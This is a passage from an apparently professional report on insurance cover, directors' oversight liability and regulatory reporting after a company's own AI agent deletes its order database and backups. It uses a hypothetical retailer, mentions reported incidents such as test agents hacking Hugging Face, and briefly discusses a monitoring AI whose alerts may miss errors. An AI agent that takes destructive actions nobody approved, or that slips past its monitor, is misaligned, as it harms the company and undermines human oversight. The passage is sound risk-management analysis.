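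Rosanes reported 4,078 state-level filing records by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). One insurer can account for dozens of these records by filing in every state, and a filing being in force does not mean that any particular customer's policy contains the exclusion. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately, but a broker at Gallagher told Lerner in April that only a few had started (*Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*).

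Ropes & Gray advises companies to find out whether their insurer has filed an exclusion it doesn't yet use, because the insurer could add it at the next renewal with little warning.

### Cyber wording and the reported 10% caps

In August, Reuters reported that cyber insurers were mainly clarifying how their wording applied to AI instead of adding exclusions, and that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing theirs. QBE says its cyber policy covers the losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, but that leaves open whether a deletion by the customer's own agent counts as one.

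Beazley followed in September with an endorsement (an amendment to the policy) that expressly addresses AI-related events. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) describes it as a clarification of existing cover, and Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026) adds that the policy's existing terms still apply. If those terms require an attacker, the endorsement probably won't cover mistakes made by a company's own agent.

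A policy may also contain sublimits, which are lower ceilings on payment for one kind of loss. In April the Financial Times reported that QBE and Beazley had drafted wording that would limit payouts for specified AI losses to about 10% of the policy's value. The sublimits were much narrower than this suggests, according to Life Insurance International's account of the report. QBE's applied to "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's AI models to use them without paying, and was about $250,000 on a $5 million policy, or 5%. Beazley's applied to regulatory breaches, and Beazley said the wording was a draft that no active policy contained.

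The insurance broker Assured argued in its response, *FT Coverage on AI and Cyber Insurance* (2026), that the sublimits added cover for losses that policies had not clearly included before. Assured knew of no cyber claim that an insurer had denied because AI was involved. The details support Assured, although brokers have a reason to reassure their customers. Nobody has shown that cyber insurers generally cap all AI losses at 10%. Other brokers and lawyers told the Financial Times they feared that insurers would extend the sublimits to more kinds of loss, so a board should still know what such a cap would cost.

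Policy wording may keep changing. An executive at the cyber insurance firm Resilience told Claims Journal in October that many insurers had "tapped their brakes" after OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face (*As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply*, 2026). However, the same article cites the broker Marsh's finding that global cyber insurance prices had fallen for 13 quarters in a row. Insurers still competing for customers may agree to better wording, so this is a good time to ask for it.

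### The insurers' case for excluding AI

Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI agents have produced few. Insurers also worry about many customers claiming at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of a single bad unit. Companies that share an AI model could likewise all make claims over the same error. According to Salangsang, an executive at the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error.

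Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the three forms. He told Insurance Journal that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse to insure a customer at all. The retailer is better off with a general liability policy that lacks AI cover than with no policy.

There is also some evidence that insurers don't yet know what to look for. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to underwriters, examined 357 public AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. Those controls include login checks and software patches, which can't detect whether an authorised action is sensible. However, many of the incidents involved harms such as discrimination and had little to do with production access.

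Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI is part of an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, but Studer's point is hard to rebut. If an engineer deletes a database after bad advice from an AI tool, a broad exclusion could remove cover for what is mainly human error.

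The insurers' argument justifies limiting cover for events that hit thousands of customers at once. It is a weaker reason to exclude the loss from one retailer's deleted database, which is no larger than many ransomware losses insurers already cover.

### Insurance sold for AI losses

Several insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, but most of it would pay only part of the retailer's loss.

Munich Re's aiSure policies cover inaccurate AI systems, and its subsidiary HSB sells AI liability insurance. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026) reports that both define AI to include any statistical model that "takes an autonomous action", so agents clearly qualify. The retailer would still have to ask whether deleting a database counts as an inaccuracy.

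Armilla's policy comes closest to covering the retailer's problem. Chaucer, which sells it alongside its own cyber insurance, describes it as liability insurance for wrong outputs, poor performance or "AI agent actions" where no cyber event has occurred. The AI policy's limit is $25 million or more, and the cyber policy's is $10 million. The two policies have agreed rules for dividing a loss, which make it harder for each insurer to insist that the other should pay.

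Liability insurance pays what the retailer owes to others, so a $25 million limit would not cover the whole $25 million loss. The $8.4 million of lost margin and the cost of rebuilding the order records are the retailer's own losses, which it would have to claim under the cyber policy.

| Cover | What triggers it | What it leaves the retailer without |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure | An inaccurate AI system | Possibly everything, if a deletion isn't an inaccuracy |
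| Armilla, with Chaucer | Liability from an agent's actions, without a cyber event | Its own lost sales and rebuilding costs |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, missing rights to use data, or breaches of the EU's AI Act | Everything, because the cover is for companies that develop their own models |
| Testudo | Other people's losses from AI outputs | Its own losses |

Kenneally told Hinton that specialist policies are usually narrow and that their limits can be low for the risk. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* suggests filling the gaps with a captive, an insurance company that the business itself owns. A captive can help a large group put money aside, but a retailer that earns $29 million a year would still pay for its own $25 million loss.

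### The retailer's $25 million loss

Suppose the retailer's cyber policy has a limit of $20 million and a retention of $0.5 million, the part of each loss the retailer bears first. The insurer pays the loss above the retention, up to the limit. The table shows what the retailer would bear in three cases, using the loss estimates before any recovery. The last column uses the earlier assumption of 0.2 deletions a year, one in ten of which destroys the backups.

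| How the policy responds | Ordinary deletion ($1.75 million) | Worst case ($25 million) | Expected annual loss the retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| It covers the loss in full | $0.5 million | $5 million | $0.19 million |
| A $2 million AI sublimit applies | $0.5 million | $23 million | $0.55 million |
| An AI exclusion applies | $1.75 million | $25 million | $0.815 million |

In the worst case, the loss above the retention is $24.5 million. With full cover, the insurer pays $20 million and the retailer pays $5 million, including the retention. With the sublimit, the insurer pays only $2 million.

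The sublimit makes no difference to an ordinary deletion, so a company could have several small claims paid as expected and conclude that its insurance worked. It would discover the sublimit only when a deletion also destroyed the backups. The sublimit would then be almost as bad as the exclusion, because either one would cost the retailer most of a year's profit.

Full cover reduces the retailer's expected annual loss by about $0.6 million, which is roughly what this part of the insurance is worth on average. The retailer might pay more than that to avoid the worst case. The figure isn't comparable with its whole cyber premium, which also pays for cover against ordinary hackers.

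Insurance doesn't replace the separate backups. If the agent can reach the backups and the policy has a $2 million sublimit, the retailer has about a 2% chance a year of bearing a $23 million loss. If the backups are separate and the retailer has no insurance, it has about a 0.2% chance a year of bearing a $25 million loss.

### Reviewing the policies

The general counsel and the broker should check one loss at a time against every policy the company holds. If they start with the policies instead, they can easily miss a loss that no policy covers.

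1. **Scenario.** Use the worst cases from the agent register, written out in enough detail for an insurer to answer. For the retailer, that means the deleted database and backups, then a weekend of wrong refunds.

2. **Trigger.** Find the definition of the insured event, and check whether it needs an outside attacker, malicious intent or unauthorised access. If it does, ask for an endorsement that names mistakes by the company's own agents. A broker's opinion that the policy "should respond" is not a substitute, because the insurer isn't bound by it.

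3. **Exclusion.** Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover through definitions and revised forms without adding anything labelled as an AI exclusion, so counsel should compare the whole policy with last year's. If the insurer insists on an exclusion, Jones Day suggests removing phrases such as "arising out of" and keeping cover for security failures and incidental use of AI.

4. **Sublimit.** Establish which losses it applies to and whether other claims can use it up. Counsel should also check how the policy counts claims, a problem that Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan raise for repeated AI errors under E&O policies. Suppose 300 brands each claim $20,000 from the retailer after one outage, and its E&O policy has a $0.5 million retention. If the policy treats them as one claim, the insurer pays $5.5 million. If it treats them as 300 claims, each is below the retention and the insurer pays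 nothing.

5. **Waiting period.** Cyber policies often pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted a set number of hours. With a 12-hour wait, the retailer would bear the first $0.3 million of lost margin itself. On an ordinary deletion, if the retention applied as well, its share would rise from $0.5 million to $0.8 million. In the worst case the wait changes nothing, because the loss is far above the limit anyway.

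6. **Notice.** A late report can cost the company its cover, and some policies require the insurer's consent before the company hires specialists. Engineers who spend a weekend restoring data are unlikely to think of this, so the incident plan should name the person who tells the insurers. That person should notify every insurer that might have to pay, since nobody will know on the first day which policy applies. Morgan Lewis advises keeping logs of the agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals, because the claim may depend on them.

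7. **Answers on the application.** If the retailer wrote that it keeps its backups separate, and the maintenance agent can delete both copies, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim or cancel the policy. The person who completes the form often works in finance and has never seen the agent's permissions, so an engineer should check the answers against the register. A form without AI questions doesn't remove the problem. Insurance Business' *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* quotes a British broker who said that insurers had no consistent set of questions about AI use and largely expected brokers to volunteer whatever was material. The retailer should disclose in writing that an agent can change its order database, even if this raises the premium.

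## What directors owe and when they can be sued

If the maintenance agent destroys the order database and its backups, the $25 million loss falls on the retailer and its insurers. Shareholders may then try to make the directors repay it. They would usually bring an oversight claim, which alleges that directors, in bad faith, failed to set up a system for monitoring risk or ignored the one they had. Lawyers often call this a Caremark claim, after a Delaware case. Delaware judges have developed most of the law on these claims because most large US public companies are Delaware corporations. This example assumes the retailer is one too.

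An oversight claim belongs to the company. Shareholders bring it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money they win goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholders must first show that a majority of the directors couldn't judge the matter fairly, usually because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The shareholders must show this with specific facts before they can question any witnesses.

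### The duty of oversight

*Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Court of Chancery concluded that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this duty and said directors breach it if they fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it.

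Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they weren't doing their job. Even extreme carelessness is not enough. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but the court upheld the dismissal of the suit against its directors. The bank had a reasonable reporting system, and the shareholders had not shown that the board knew the system was failing.

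The bad-faith standard makes these claims hard to win, but shareholders bring them because directors are usually protected from paying damages for carelessness. Delaware allows a company's charter to include this protection, called an exculpation clause, and most large companies have one. *Stone* treated a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which no charter can excuse. If shareholders could prove only that the retailer's directors were slow to understand AI, the clause would protect the directors from damages.

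In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let an oversight claim proceed over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, which had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about the contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, food safety was "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", according to a passage quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). A board that makes no effort to learn about a compliance issue so critical to its business may be acting in bad faith.

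In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers owe the same duty within their own areas. It found that shareholders had adequately alleged that the executive David Fairhurst consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*, 2023). Five weeks later the court dismissed the whole suit because the shareholders couldn't show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) suggests that the dismissal puts the January opinion's weight as a precedent in question.

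A technology chief should still take the opinion seriously. Exculpation clauses can't protect officers in derivative suits, even when the claim is only gross negligence, and the technology chief is likely to learn about an agent's mistakes long before the directors do.

### The two Boeing rulings

Two suits against Boeing's directors show what a board can do to protect itself. Both concerned airplane safety and came before the same judge, Morgan Zurn, but only one survived.

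The first followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. The case settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to have at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety.

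The second suit followed an accident in January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put them back. They kept no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August.

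| | 737 MAX crashes (2021 ruling) | Door plug (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | None of the board's five committees covered airplane safety | A safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Meetings | The audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before its grounding | The board discussed safety at every meeting, and the committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
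| News of incidents | No formal process for bringing safety problems to the board | A target of 24 hours for telling the board or committee about significant incidents |
| After the accident | The board accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe | The committee met within a day, twice more the following week, and then had the factory inspected |

Boeing's board set up the safety committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash, and the settlement later added requirements for reporting to the committee. In the door-plug suit, the directors based much of their defence on the reforms that followed the crashes.

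In 95 pages of their complaint, the door-plug shareholders listed reports in which management told the board about inexperienced workers, defective parts, missing records and debris left inside planes, and they argued that these were all red flags. Zurn disagreed for three reasons. Many of the reports described ordinary business risks. Others didn't tell the board what the shareholders said it should have known, such as the subject of the regulator's inquiries. And some had nothing to do with the missing bolts. Zurn also worried that the shareholders' theory would let shareholders use thorough reporting as evidence against the directors who had asked for it.

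The closest call was probably over "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. Management told the board in 2022 and 2023 that workers were sometimes doing this incorrectly. In 2023 it also said that the rate had been steady since 2021 and that the remedies had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn still saw no red flag, because management had studied the causes, introduced mandatory training and kept adjusting its approach. Another judge might be less patient, so if an agent's error rate has stayed the same for two years despite several attempts to fix it, directors should at least ask whether to take away some of its access.

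Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes the law. Yim, Cohen and colleagues think it may narrow directors' liability (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, 2026), while Debevoise treats it as confirming an already high bar for such claims (*Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims*, 2026). Debevoise's reading is more convincing because Zurn relied almost entirely on earlier cases.

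Boeing itself still faced consequences despite the dismissal. The US aviation regulator capped its production of the 737 MAX, and a court refused to dismiss federal claims that the company had misled investors about safety.

### Business risk and legal compliance

Delaware judges are reluctant to decide in hindsight whether a board took too much business risk. Directors can misjudge how much to spend on backups, for example, without being liable. But they may not let the company break the law, so oversight claims are strongest when a board ignored evidence of illegal conduct.

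The nearest precedents for a deleted database are probably two failed cybersecurity suits that Zurn cites. In the Marriott case (2021), shareholders sued after hackers broke into the reservation system of Marriott's subsidiary Starwood. The board had received updates about security measures that needed improvement, but the court refused to treat these as red flags. In a 2022 suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, the judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though an extreme case might do so.

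On this view, most of the retailer's $25 million is business risk, but the part that comes from breaking the European rule on restoring personal data promptly is not. A board that knew the company couldn't comply would have a harder time defending itself.

The law is unsettled on what counts as a red flag. Zurn quoted one earlier decision under which a warning that the company was heading for a "corporate trauma" can be enough, and another that requires an obvious violation of law. The Boeing claim failed both tests, so Zurn didn't have to choose between them. The retailer's shareholders would prefer the first test, which is wider, and would point out that the directors had seen an estimate of a 2% chance each year of losing most of a year's profit.

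Some agents carry much more legal risk than the retailer's. A bank's agent that closes money-laundering alerts, or a hospital's agent that edits patient records, could break the law many times before it caused a large financial loss. The agent register ranks agents by the damage they can do, so these may not appear near the top. The general counsel should therefore add a column for the laws each agent could cause the company to break.

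A board is in the worst position when it knowingly breaks the law for profit. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, shareholders alleged that the chief executive had flouted mine-safety law to cut costs and that the board had gone along. A board would risk a similar accusation if it learned that an AI agent was breaching privacy law and kept the agent running to save money.

### Whether AI makes directors personally liable

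The Boeing rulings don't support the claim, which directors often hear, that AI has made them personally liable for its mistakes. In the 737 MAX crashes, software that acted on a single faulty sensor pushed the planes' noses down. Even an error that serious would not have been enough on its own, and the suit went ahead because of what the board had failed to monitor. In the door-plug case, the directors won even though Boeing's manufacturing had plainly failed.

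The table applies the rulings to three versions of the retailer's board, each of which loses $25 million in the same deletion.

| What the board did | Shareholders' best argument | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never discussed AI agents, and nobody had the job of reporting on them | Every sale depends on the order database, so the board ignored a critical risk, as at Blue Bell | Uncertain, because the risk is mostly a business one |
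| Read the loss estimate, then postponed moving the backups until after the busy season and recorded why | The directors knew about the danger and chose wrongly | Dismissal |
| Learned twice that the agent was deleting records the law requires the company to keep, and asked nothing | The directors knew of illegal conduct and did nothing | The suit could well proceed |

The agent and the loss are the same in every row, so using AI does not by itself make directors liable, though boards that have never discussed their agents have reason for concern. Even if a suit succeeds, insurers usually pay, as they did for Boeing's directors, but an AI exclusion in the directors' and officers' policy could remove that protection.

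No Delaware court seems to have ruled on an oversight claim about AI. In mid-2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis were still predicting how judges would approach one (*How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). The August ruling on Boeing was about manufacturing. Shareholders brought derivative suits over AI at Adobe and Microsoft in 2026, but those concern the data used to train models, so a ruling in either would offer little guidance on a claim about an agent that damages live systems.

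The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. Matera focuses mainly on companies that use AI to detect problems, for example by screening transactions or sorting internal complaints. If the AI misses a problem, directors get no warning, so they can't consciously ignore one. But they can consciously ignore signs that the monitoring itself has stopped working.

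Suppose the retailer uses a second AI system to watch its maintenance agent, and alerts fall from 40 a month to 3 while the agent's workload doubles. The agent may have improved, or the monitor may be missing its mistakes. A director who sees both numbers and doesn't ask why alerts fell has less excuse than one who never saw them. Matera also notes that Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on competent experts, but that it protects them less if they hand over the whole task and never check whether they should still rely on those experts.

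Matera's general argument is persuasive, although it misdescribes *Stone* as a case in which liability depended on the directors' failure to respond to repeated violations. The directors in *Stone* won, which supports Matera's conclusion better because it shows that a monitoring system can fail badly without making the board liable.

The evidence may be harder to produce when an agent is involved. Bongiorno and colleagues warn that opaque AI systems make it more difficult to find out what went wrong after an incident and to reassure a court about it. If management can't explain why the agent deleted the database, the directors will depend even more on records of what they asked and decided.

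### What shareholders can see, and what minutes should show

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and they generally do this before they sue. Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025) reported that Zurn had refused to let the door-plug shareholders gather further evidence for their complaint, so they had to rely on what they had obtained under section 220. The board's own papers are therefore much of the evidence at the stage where most oversight claims are decided.

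Delaware amended section 220 in 2025 to focus stockholders' inspection rights on formal records such as minutes and board papers. This gives directors another reason to keep those records complete, but counsel should check the current wording before answering an inspection request.

In the door-plug case the records helped the directors. The shareholders had quoted them at length, which allowed Zurn to read them in full and see what management had done about each problem. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend detailed records for this reason. Their firm represented Boeing and its directors, so they naturally present the ruling as a success for good governance, but the opinion supports their view. Lawyers had given similar advice after the rulings against directors. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) based theirs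 on *Marchand*, and Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) added that boards should document their work in a form they can give to shareholders.

The retailer's minutes would be almost useless if they recorded only that "the committee received an update on AI". Better minutes might record that the committee reviewed the March restore test, which took 41 hours against a target of 30, and that a director asked whether the maintenance agent could still delete the backups, and management said it could. They might also record that the committee told management to move the backups by 30 June and named the person who would report back in July.

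That minute shows what the board received, what it asked, what it decided and who had to act. It also commits the board to follow up. If the July minutes don't mention the backups and the agent deletes them in September, shareholders will have written proof that the directors knew about the problem and apparently forgot it. A board should keep a list of these commitments and review it at each meeting. When directors decide to accept a risk, the minutes should give their reason, because a court can defer to a business judgment only if there is some sign the board made one.

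The door-plug ruling should reassure directors who would rather not receive reports of an agent's near misses for fear that shareholders will later call those reports red flags. Boeing's directors received three years of bad news and won the case. The case against Blue Bell's directors centered on how little information they apparently received about food safety.

### Reviews under legal privilege

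Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the retailer couldn't use it to hide that its agent deleted a database. Copying a lawyer into an engineer's email doesn't make the email privileged.

The agent register, restore tests and loss estimates should be ordinary business records. The company needs them to run its systems, so a court would probably not treat them as privileged, and the directors may later want to show them to a judge. A privileged review makes more sense when the company needs legal advice on a specific question, such as whether an agent's actions have broken the law or who might sue after a serious incident. Counsel should commission that review, set its questions and limit who receives the report.

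Even that may not be enough. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged for it. The court concluded that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. The retailer could reduce this risk by commissioning a factual account for engineers to use in repairing the system and a separate legal analysis for counsel.

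Directors who rely on a privileged review to prove that they acted in good faith may have to disclose it. Delaware courts can also give privileged documents to shareholders who show good cause. The minutes should therefore record that the board took legal advice and what it decided, even if they leave out the advice itself.

### What Australian regulators expect of boards

Delaware law requires only that directors make an honest effort. Australia's financial regulators also expect that effort to be competent, and they check before anything has gone wrong.

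APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed AI use at a selected group of large firms in late 2025 and wrote to all the firms it supervises on 30 April 2026. It found that boards were keen on AI's benefits but many were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on the risks. They relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations.

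APRA's findings about access match the causes of the losses at PocketOS and Amazon. The firms APRA reviewed had not yet adjusted their systems for managing identity and access to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". Firms often relied on written policy or later detection to control staff use of unapproved AI tools, and lacked technical restrictions to prevent it. Many internal audit and risk teams also lacked the skills to assess agents. APRA's letter doesn't state how many firms it reviewed or how many had each weakness.

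APRA expects a board to understand AI well enough to set direction and challenge management. The board must also oversee an AI strategy that fits the company's risk appetite, with clearly defined triggers for action when a system doesn't work as expected. From executives, APRA wants, among other things:

- an inventory of AI tools and uses, with someone accountable for each system from design until the company retires it
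- strong control of privileged access, and controls over what agents do
- human involvement in high-risk decisions
- a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation.

Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, describe these as the regulator's first published expectations of boards specifically about AI. When APRA announced its letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage. But existing rules already require firms to manage AI risks, and APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action against firms that fail to do so, and pursue enforcement where appropriate.

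A board that relied honestly on a vendor's presentation would probably defeat an oversight claim in Delaware, but APRA would treat the same reliance as a weakness and could tell the firm to fix it. A Delaware claim seeks damages from the directors personally, while the action APRA threatens in its letter is against the firm.

The markets regulator, ASIC (2026), wrote to licensed financial firms and their directors on 8 May. Its letter is about outsiders who use advanced AI to attack companies and doesn't discuss a firm's own agents, although some commentary groups the two letters together. Its advice on evidence also applies to those agents. ASIC wants directors to be able to show why they believe their controls work, using test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent checks. It asked firms to put the letter before their boards. It also cited its case against FIIG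 Securities, which a court ordered to pay A$2.5 million over cybersecurity failures.

The two regulators then held nine roundtables in June and July with more than 600 attendees. One theme in their joint release, ASIC (2026), was that boards should decide before a crisis what their risk appetite and recovery priorities are and who has authority to escalate a problem, because AI leaves less time to respond.

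Neither letter binds the retailer, which is not a financial firm. Its directors could still apply ASIC's test when management tells them the backups are safe, and ask for the result of the last timed restore.

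## Reporting an incident to investors and regulators

A company may have to report a deletion by its own agent even if nobody broke in. Most reporting rules depend on what happened to the data or the business, and few require an attacker. Suppose the retailer's maintenance agent uses the credential the company gave it to delete the order database and its backups at 8 p.m. on a Friday, and the lost records include those of European shoppers. The earliest reporting deadline could fall on Saturday evening.

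### Item 1.05 of Form 8-K

US listed companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05, which the SEC added in 2023, gives a company four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. If the retailer makes that decision on the Tuesday after the deletion, it has to file by the following Monday.

A company must make the decision "without unreasonable delay", so it can't put it off to avoid the deadline. The SEC's release adopting the rule gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as a board committee deliberately meeting later than it normally could, or a company extending its own deadlines for rating an incident's severity. The company may choose whether the board, a committee or its officers decide. Officers are usually the better choice, provided they tell the committee at once, because they can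 meet at short notice.

The filing describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely material impact. It can omit technical details that would hinder the repair. If the company doesn't yet have information the rule requires, it says so and files an amendment within four business days of finding out. River Financial filed under Item 1.05 in June 2026 and amended the filing three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a firm that sells data on company filings. The US Attorney General can delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety, but a filing about a retailer's lost orders is unlikely to qualify.

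Banks want the SEC to drop the rule. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that five trade associations asked the SEC in April to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the campaign was still going in June. The rule appears to have survived so far, judging by Equibles' *What Companies Tell Investors After a Cyberattack*, a study of Item 1.05 filings published on 1 December 2026, but counsel should still check its status before relying on it. One common objection to the rule, that early disclosure tips off attackers, is weak when the company's own agent did the damage.

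### Whether a valid credential makes the deletion "authorized"

Item 1.05 applies only to a "cybersecurity incident", which the SEC defines as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or data. The retailer's lawyers might argue that nothing unauthorised happened, because the agent had a valid credential and permission to delete.

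The SEC's release makes this argument weak. Someone had asked whether the definition included accidents, such as chance outages with no malicious actor. The SEC kept the word "unauthorized" but explained, "In general, we believe that an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence." On that reading, the deletion was "unauthorized" because nobody at the retailer had approved it.

Some doubt remains about whether the rule covers the retailer's deletion. In the SEC's example, a company accidentally exposes customer data to outsiders, but the retailer's deletion involves no outsider. The SEC's explanation also appears in the release, not in the rule itself. And the SEC did not adopt another suggestion to cover any incident that materially disrupts operations, regardless of its cause. The hardest case would be a deletion that an engineer approved by mistake, because the engineer did authorise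 it.

A company would be unwise to rely on this argument to stay silent about a material loss. Investors will soon notice that a retailer can't fill its orders, and the rules against misleading them apply whether or not Item 1.05 does. The argument could also hurt the company's insurance claim. If the company tells the SEC that nothing unauthorised happened, a cyber insurer whose policy requires "unauthorized access" may use that statement against the claim.

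The definition includes systems a company uses but does not own, so the database counts even if it sits on a hosting provider's servers. The retailer would report what it knows and would not have to seek information from the provider outside their normal channels.

### Judging materiality when the cost is unknown

An incident is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell the shares. The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold for incidents because some serious harms are hard to price. A company also has to consider harm to its reputation and to its relationships with customers and suppliers, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations.

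The company can decide whether an incident is material before it knows the final cost. If the incident affects its "crown jewels", the systems it could hardly operate without, the SEC expects that it may know enough to decide while the investigation is still going on. The order database is clearly one of these systems, since all the retailer's sales pass through it.

On Saturday morning the retailer's officers can start from their existing loss estimates. If the backups survive, the loss is about $1.75 million, or 6% of a year's profit, which is probably not material unless there is other harm. In the busiest week of the year it would be about $4 million, or 14%, which is much harder to dismiss. If the backups are gone, the estimate is $25 million, and the incident is material even without counting the missing orders. The officers should find out whether any usable backup exists before they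 debate dollar figures. They shouldn't subtract insurance money that no insurer has agreed to pay.

The definition includes a series of related occurrences, so if the stock agent corrupts a few hundred records a day for two months, the company has to judge the combined effect of those errors.

A company that thinks an incident is not material, or hasn't decided, can disclose it voluntarily under Item 8.01 (other events). Upbound Group did this in 2026 and promised to reconsider if the facts changed. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC cybersecurity disclosure trends 2025 update on corporate reporting practices* noted that more companies were using Item 8.01 for incidents that were not material. Voluntary disclosure suits an outage that customers are already discussing in public, but the company still has to decide whether the incident is material.

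### European deadlines

The deletion is a breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the retailer must notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must also tell the people affected without undue delay. The 72 hours include weekends, and the retailer can supply missing details later.

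If the retailer restores everything from backup in 30 hours, it may not have to notify anyone, but it must keep a record of the breach. In the worst case, it should notify the regulator, because shoppers could lose money if nobody can tell what they paid for. Losing coat orders probably doesn't put people at high risk, but a hospital losing medication records would.

A company with no establishment in the EU has to notify the regulator in every member state where affected people live, because it can't report to a single lead regulator. A US retailer that ships across Europe should therefore prepare the contact list in advance.

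The European Commission has proposed easing these rules. CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus* explains that companies would have 96 hours to notify the regulator, and only of high-risk breaches. They would report through a single EU entry point, which would also serve the other two European laws described below. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* shows that the proposal was still going through the European Parliament in mid-2026. Companies should plan for 72 hours until a new deadline takes effect.

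NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It also covers online marketplaces, which could include the retailer because other brands sell through its site. Organisations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. The early warning must state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, which implies that non-malicious incidents are reportable too. For marketplaces, a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, is enough to make an incident significant, so even the retailer's $1.75 million deletion would probably qualify.

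DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, has the shortest deadline. A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. DORA's definition of an incident refers to "unplanned" events, so a bank has little room to argue that an agent's action doesn't count because the agent had valid credentials. Without an attacker, an incident is generally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. These include costs above €100,000 and more than two hours' downtime of a service that supports a critical function. A bank whose agent deleted its payments database could cross both within a few hours.

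### The rules in one table

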